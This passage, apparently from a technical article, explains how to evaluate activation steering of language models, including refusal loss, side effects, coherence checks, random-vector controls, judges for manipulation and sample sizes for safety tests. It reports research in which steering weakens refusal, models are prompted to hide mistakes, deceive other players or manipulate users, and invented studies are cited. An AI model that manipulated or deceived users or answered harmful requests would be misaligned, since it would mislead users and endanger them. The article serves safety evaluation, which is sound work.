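where r · v is the dot product. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues did this, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers can recreate the component that the operator removed.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to remove. Their method, CAST, starts with a random direction r and adjusts it using three measurements:

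- The safety loss measures how much steering lowers the probability of refusal words on harmful requests.
- The effect loss measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on prompts for the target behaviour have moved from those under the original vector.
- The false-refusal loss measures how much steering raises the probability of refusal words on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

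For the safety loss, let p be the unsteered probability of a refusal word and q its probability under steering. The loss at one token is the sum of p ln(p/q) over a short list of refusal words. If "cannot" is the only word on the list and steering lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss is 0.8 × ln 2, or 0.55. If steering raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is −0.09. The optimisation therefore favours refusing more than the unsteered model does, which is why it also needs a constraint on false refusals. The full problem is

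minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε_e and L_false ≤ ε_f

Li and Kasneci set ε_f to zero, so the new vector should not increase refusal of harmless requests at all, and ε_e to 0.003 or 0.005. They solve the problem by minimising

L_safety + λ_e (L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f (L_false − ε_f)

After each optimisation step, each of the two weights λ rises if the new vector violates that weight's constraint and falls if the vector satisfies it with a margin. Optimising each steering vector takes 90 to 120 minutes on one data-centre GPU and does not change the model. The method then rescales the vector to its original length.

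They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six kinds of adversarial prompt, three of which were not used in the optimisation. The table gives the average attack success rate at a coefficient of 1, with the rate for the worst combination of behaviour and prompt type in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
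|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering, and brought Llama to within one point of its unsteered average. The improvement held for the unfamiliar adversarial prompts and for coefficients up to 1.5 in either direction, several times larger than those used in the optimisation. False refusals of difficult harmless requests were at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered rate.

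The new vectors also kept most of the intended effect. On average, the change in judged behaviour was 105% of the original for Qwen2.5 7B, 113% for Llama and 88% for Qwen2.5 14B. Li and Kasneci take the figures above 100% as a sign that the harmful component partly competes with the useful one. Rescaling may explain some of the gain. If v is (−3, 4) and the first number is the part that weakens refusal, removing that part gives (0, 4), and restoring the original length of 5 gives (0, 5), which makes the useful part 25% larger.

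This experiment shows why a limit on disturbance does not protect refusal. The original and cleaned vectors have the same length, and the effect constraint keeps their next-token probabilities almost identical on prompts for the target behaviour, at least at the weaker coefficients used in the optimisation. Perplexity on those prompts should therefore be nearly the same for both vectors, even though one raises Llama's average attack success by 11 points and the other by less than one.

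The constraints are needed to keep false refusals low. With the corrigibility vector on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points, and dropping both constraints raised them by 50. The learned direction also differs between vectors, so an operator can't simply reuse one. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions from their three behaviours and removed the result from a sycophancy vector for Qwen2.5 7B, which cut the average rise in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. They had chosen three behaviours that respond well to steering, so the rise might be harder to reduce for vectors with weaker or less consistent effects.

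### Changes that appear only as rates

CAST protects refusal because its losses measure refusal. Steering can also change a model's biases, moral judgements and political leanings, which those losses don't measure. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used five steering methods to make the models comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, then tested the models' other behaviours on 17 datasets. These cover harmfulness, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, social behaviour such as sycophancy, and normative judgement, which includes moral dilemmas and political views.

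Their summary of the side effects is a root mean square. If d is the change in the score on one dataset, and n is the number of datasets outside the target category, then

entanglement = √( (1/n) × Σ d² )

Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but it also hides their direction. If one dataset changes by 20 points and the other four do not change, the result is 8.9.

Social behaviour and normative judgement changed most, whichever goal the researchers steered the models towards. The largest average change in any category was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. The worst single deterioration in social behaviour was 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case, so a budget based on reasoning benchmarks would have given little warning of the changes in other categories.

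The side effects also differed between models. Steering Llama to comply with harmful requests severely worsened its explicit bias (its tendency to agree with toxic statements about demographic groups) and its answers to moral dilemmas. Steering Qwen the same way had negligible effects on both. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the prompt moved Gemma's political choices to the left and Llama's to the right. In one Llama experiment on reducing these hallucinations, a conditional version of the method, meant to limit side effects, made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, increased its bias and made its answers to moral dilemmas worse.

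Siu and colleagues did not measure fluency as an outcome, so their results can't show whether perplexity rose along with the side effects. They did make a related check when selecting settings by comparing next-token probabilities with and without steering at the end of ordinary instructions, using a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 as the threshold. Bias and political views fluctuated most in the runs without this check, which suggests that limiting the change in these probabilities helps, but substantial side effects remained in runs with it.

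An answer containing dangerous instructions is harmful by itself, and a reader or classifier can identify it without seeing any others. A change in political leaning appears only over many answers, because it is normal for a model to agree with a single left- or right-leaning statement, even without steering.

Perplexity is especially insensitive to changes of this kind, because each answer remains probable. Suppose the unsteered model chooses the left-leaning statement 60% of the time, and steering reduces this to 40%. The choice takes one token in a 20-token answer, and the other tokens stay the same. When the unsteered model scores the answers, the expected loss on that token rises from 0.673 to 0.754, which raises perplexity by 0.4%. No plausible fluency limit would rule out this steering, even though it reverses which statement the model chooses more often.

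Measuring the rate directly takes more answers than many steering studies use. An operator needs about 390 independent answers with steering and 390 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift half that size takes nearly 1,600 of each. Asking the same questions in both conditions can reduce these numbers if the model's answers are otherwise stable.

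Weakened refusal has both problems. Each harmful answer is visible by itself, but unsteered models also produce some, so measuring the damage done by steering requires comparing the rates of harmful answers with and without it. Rare failures are also easy to miss, because a steered model that refuses all of 100 randomly chosen harmful requests could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%.

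## Combining fluency with other tests before accepting a setting

A setting can pass a fluency limit and still produce wrong sums, false statements or answers to harmful requests, so an operator has to test for each of these separately. The procedure below combines steps from several studies, none of which tested the whole sequence. The test that uses the fewest resources comes first, so that fewer settings reach the tests that use more.

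1. Reject settings that produce degenerate text, using a fluency rule.
2. Test abilities against a capability budget.
3. Test factual accuracy against source texts or known answers.
4. Test whether the model still refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. Use plain prompts and shifted ones, meaning prompts with unusual or adversarial wording.
5. Freeze the setting and repeat the tests on new prompts.
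6. Monitor the answers in use.

| Step | Rough cost for one setting | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate text | 100 to 300 answers and a script | Loops, gibberish, stray languages |
| Abilities | About 850 written solutions per ability | Lost arithmetic, knowledge or reasoning |
| Factual accuracy | A few hundred answers, reference texts, and a judge checked against people | Invented facts, misleading omissions |
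| Safety | At least 300 requests for each type of prompt, and a classifier | Weakened refusal, overrefusal |
| Freeze and retest | All of the above again | Results that looked good by chance |
| Monitoring | A script for every answer, and people to read a sample | Problems with prompts and conversations missing from the tests |

The figure of 850 is for a 3-point budget. If the first step removes six of nine coefficients, the operator avoids generating about 5,100 solutions.

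### Broken text can score as harmless

A fluency test is still necessary because broken text distorts safety scores. A classifier that detects dangerous content scores "lovely lovely lovely" as harmless, while a test that treats every answer except a refusal as a successful attack scores it as harmful.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used 313 harmful requests to test steering that makes a model misbehave. At a coefficient of 3, only 63 answers passed its coherence threshold, and at 5, the strongest setting, only four did. An operator who counted coherent harmful answers would find at most four at that setting, and could conclude that the model was safe when it had mostly stopped giving coherent answers.

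To avoid this, an operator can count an answer as a success only if it is both harmless and coherent. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses a score of this kind for steering meant to suppress a behaviour:

score = (1/n) × Σ (1 − Mᵢ) × Qᵢ

Here Mᵢ is 1 if answer i shows the unwanted behaviour, Qᵢ is 1 if the answer is coherent, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose a model responds to 100 harmful requests with 5 harmful answers, 40 incoherent ones and 55 coherent refusals. It avoids harmful answers 95% of the time, but its score is only 0.55.

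Simple scripts can find much of the broken text. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) treats an answer as degenerate if one token makes up more than 40% of it, or if its type-token ratio (distinct tokens divided by total tokens) is below 0.3. The second test would catch a long "Carrots are carrot" loop, which passes Khan and colleagues' filter. *Selective Steering* (2026) also measures repeated four-word sequences and characters from unexpected writing systems.

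### The coherence gap

Many safety evaluations of steering report refusals and harmful answers without checking whether the text is still coherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) call this the coherence gap. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B malicious system prompts (standing instructions) that told the models to hide their mistakes or dismiss users' distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

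An LLM judge scored the intended trait and coherence separately, each from 0 to 100. For each method, the researchers kept only the settings that preserved at least 90% of the coherence the model had with a benign prompt and no steering, then chose the one with the highest trait score.

They compared three steering methods. Uniform steering adds the same vector at every token. Target steering and mirror steering change only activations that a classifier places on the wrong side of a boundary. Target steering moves these activations to a fixed point along the vector, and mirror steering moves them across the boundary by an amount proportional to their distance from it. The table shows the settings chosen for Llama, with MMLU changes measured from an unsteered accuracy of 82.2%.

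| Trait and method | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, uniform | 75 | 89 | about −13 |
| Honesty, target | 77 | 87 | about −16 |
| Honesty, mirror | 62 | 89 | about −3 |
| Compassion, uniform | 78 | 87 | about −7 |
| Compassion, target | 75 | 91 | about −4 |
| Compassion, mirror | 71 | 95 | about 0 |

All six settings met the coherence rule. Uniform and mirror steering towards honesty had the same coherence score, but uniform steering lost about ten more points on MMLU than mirror steering. Coherence was also a poor guide to honesty. With the malicious prompt and no steering, Llama scored 94 for coherence but 24 for honesty.

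Herbster and colleagues also steered impostors towards honesty in a game based on Among Us, where impostors win by deceiving the other players. The opponents' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. They attribute the rise to honesty because, they write, neither method measurably reduces capability. But target steering had lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 16 points, so some of the impostors' losses may come from worse play.

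They also tested a version of output perplexity that includes outside information. The unsteered model scored the first 50 tokens of each steered answer, with a prompt that described the mistake and told the model to be honest. With target and mirror steering on Llama, cross-entropy was lowest near the chosen strengths. On Qwen, it stayed near the level for dishonest answers, although steering had raised the judged honesty score from 31 to 66 with one method and to 54 with the other. So even with the facts in the prompt, cross-entropy did not reliably reflect the improvement in honesty.

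Ability tests can also miss a loss of coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards different personas. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Perplexity did not clearly correlate with coherence either.

### Separating the vector's meaning from general disruption

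When a setting fails a test, the operator needs to know whether the vector's direction caused the damage or whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same. Random vectors can help to answer this, provided that they disturb the model as much as the real vector does. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match them by their off-target Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For next-token probabilities p without steering and q with it, the KL divergence is

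KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) × ln( p(z) / q(z) )

with the sum running over all tokens z. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If steering changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. "Off-target" means that the prompts have nothing to do with the behaviour the vector is meant to change.

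The matching works as follows:

1. Choose a set of neutral prompts and a target divergence. Luo and colleagues accepted values from 0.09 to 0.11.
2. For every vector, real or random, search for the coefficient that reaches the target, without looking at the behaviour.
3. Measure the behaviour at those coefficients.

Giving the vectors equal length would be simpler, but it would not make the disturbances equal. For small coefficients c,

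KL ≈ ½ × c² × vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the probabilities respond to a move in each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.2 for one vector and 0.05 for another of the same length, the second needs twice the coefficient to cause the same divergence.

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues used a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. The vector raised a score based on fixed answer choices by 4.23. They compared this real vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds.

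| Control vectors | Effect exceeded by 5% of them | Vectors with a larger effect than the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random directions within the eight along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 |
| The original pairs of examples, with the sign of each difference chosen at random | 4.12 | 4 |

The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect. If their effects depended only on direction, the positive and negative ones should roughly cancel, so the average suggests that disruption itself reduced measured sycophancy. The real vector still had a much larger effect than an average disturbance of that size. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90 at the same divergence, so a limit on divergence would not distinguish between two vectors with opposite effects on the behaviour.

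The vectors with random signs are a harder comparison, and the real vector did not clearly outperform them. However, they can retain some of the original meaning, and some were near-copies of the real vector. About a quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8.

The size of a random vector's effect also depends on the experiment. Raj's matched random vectors barely changed the target behaviours. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tested steering on stories, found that one random direction lowered the rate of its target category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. It cautions that a single random direction is a limited control. With 19 random directions, a steering vector no different from them would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first.

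Comparing the real vector with matched random ones helps an operator decide what to change after a setting fails. If the random vectors reduce MMLU accuracy as much as the real one, a smaller coefficient is the natural thing to try. If only the real vector weakens refusal, its direction is the likely cause, and the operator may need a different vector or a way to remove the harmful component.

### Testing factual accuracy

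Coherence scores cannot replace a test of factual accuracy. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the coherence judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100, but they also describe an answer that scores 100 as free of hallucinations, so the two standards conflict.

A test of accuracy should include cases where the steered behaviour would be wrong. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. Across all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed. In those three, the vectors may have made the models more likely to oppose the user whatever the facts were.

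The judge also needs to be checked against human ratings. On written answers to these prompts, Luo and colleagues' automatic judge had an average F1 score of 0.56 across the categories, well below the 0.80 they had required in advance, so they used human ratings for their main conclusions. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

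Some misleading answers contain no clear error, so a judge that sees only one answer may miss them. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, also show the judge a more honest answer to the same question. To get this second answer, they steer the tested model with a vector trained on a single example to make an honest answer more probable. Only the judge's score for the original answer counts.

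In one example, the user asked whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success. The tested model cited an invented study in which 92% of experts agreed that it is crucial. The judge gave this answer a manipulation score of 2 out of 10 when the answer was scored alone, and 7 when it was scored alongside an honest alternative.

The researchers prompted Gemma 2 2B to manipulate users, for example by implying false expertise or creating artificial urgency. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a manipulative answer gets a higher manipulation score than an ordinary one. The alternatives raised the average AUROC across nine categories from 0.893 to 0.946 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.859 to 0.929 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

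The quality of the alternative matters. These are GPT-4.1's results with all nine categories combined:

| What the judge saw beside the answer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.846 |
| Another answer sampled from the same model | 0.778 |
| An answer from a model told to be honest | 0.876 |
| An answer steered towards honesty | 0.911 |

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that ineffective steering doesn't change the original assessment. The second row is evidence against this, because an unhelpful alternative made the judge worse. The weakest judge, GPT-4.1 nano, also got worse at detecting manipulation when given the steered alternatives, and its score fell from 0.813 to 0.730. On an easier test of flattering comments about poems, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.957 to 0.907, since it had already found most of the flattery without help.

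Human raters often disagreed when ranking individual answers by manipulation. Their agreement was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But across the nine categories, they judged the answers from manipulative prompts to be worse than ordinary ones 92% of the time.

The manipulation in this study came from prompts, so the results may not carry over to answers distorted by a steering vector. An operator testing a steered model can also give the judge the unsteered model's answer for comparison. A similar comparison worked well with Llama 3.1 8B as the tested model. AUROC was 0.903 when the judge received the ordinary and manipulative answers together, 0.892 with steered alternatives and 0.832 with no comparison.

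### How many harmful requests to test

If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no harmful answers in 300 trials, the upper limit p is 0.00994, or about 1%. A service that receives 10,000 similar requests could therefore give about 100 harmful answers. An operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. A single harmful answer in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%.

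The trials must also be independent. Suppose an operator combines 12 harmful requests with 25 adversarial prompts to make 300 tests. If the result depends almost entirely on the request, these amount to only 12 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 22%.

The limit applies only to the kind of prompt tested. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, adversarial prompts revealed losses of safety that mostly did not appear with plain requests, so an operator needs a separate sample for each kind of prompt. Testing 300 requests alone and with each of 25 adversarial prompts takes 7,800 answers per setting. The operator should also run the same requests without steering, and include harmless requests to detect overrefusal.

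### A decision between three coefficients

Suppose the operator of a hotel chatbot wants more enthusiastic answers and is considering coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. All the numbers in this example are invented. The operator has set these limits in advance:

- a perplexity ratio between 0.5 and 1.5, with at most 5% of answers degenerate
- a mathematics loss of at most 3 points at the lower end of the confidence interval
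- at most 20 answers with a false statement out of 300
- at most one harmful answer to 300 plain harmful requests, and at most 10 to 300 disguised ones

| Test | No steering | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm, from 0 to 4 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Perplexity ratio | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Degenerate answers to 300 ordinary requests | 0 | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| Mathematics change, lower end of interval | – | −2.1 | −2.6 | −9.0 |
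| Answers with a false statement, out of 300 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 41 |
| Harmful answers to 300 plain requests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful answers to 300 disguised requests | 6 | 7 | 33 | 2 |
| Broken answers to 300 disguised requests | 0 | 2 | 1 | 130 |

A coefficient of 3 falls within the perplexity window but fails the first step because 16% of the ordinary answers are degenerate. The operator would normally stop testing it there. The order matters because, in the later rows, this coefficient produced the fewest harmful answers to disguised requests, even though 130 answers were broken and only 56% were both coherent and harmless.

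Of the steered settings, a coefficient of 2 produces the most fluent text, with the lowest perplexity ratio and no degenerate answers to ordinary requests. It also passes the mathematics and factual accuracy tests. But it fails the safety test, because the model answers 11% of the disguised harmful requests at this setting, compared with 2% without steering.

The operator provisionally accepts a coefficient of 1, which makes the answers less enthusiastic but passes every test. At this setting, 97% of answers to disguised requests are coherent and harmless, compared with 89% at a coefficient of 2. Suppose the setting passes the tests again on new prompts, with no harmful answers to 300 plain requests and nine to 300 disguised ones. At 95% confidence, the true rates of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1% and 5%. If the operator finds this setting too weak and wants to try 1.5,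 they must repeat the whole procedure, with another set of unused prompts for the final test.

### Freezing the setting and monitoring it

Freezing a setting means recording the chosen coefficient and everything the operator fixed for the sweep, including the exact model version. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* calibrates the strength separately for each model, on the grounds that a single shared value is unsafe. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, the best layers were 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama, but 32 of 64 in Qwen. Testing 80 layers at five coefficients with 112 prompts would take 44,800 answers. Testing only ten middle layers, where Herbster and colleagues found the strongest effects, would take 5,600.

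Steering adds almost no time to text generation. Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token on Llama 3.3 70B with or without it. Almost all the extra work comes from testing and monitoring.

Monitoring matters partly because damage can build up over a conversation. When Herbster and colleagues used uniform steering to make Llama more compassionate, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. Testing only single answers would have missed this. Mirror steering kept repetition stable.

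The script that rejects degenerate text during testing can also check every answer once the model is in use. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) excludes settings with an average coherence of 2.5 or less on a five-point scale, and monitors some runs with a probe for degenerate text. A setting that averages just above 2.5 can still produce many poor passages, so a limit this loose leaves more for the monitor to catch.

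False or harmful answers are harder to monitor because someone has to judge their content. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 300 random answers has a 26% chance of seeing a harmful one. Reviewers can improve their chances by choosing answers to requests that a classifier marks as risky, but they also need some random answers in case the classifier misses a new kind of request.
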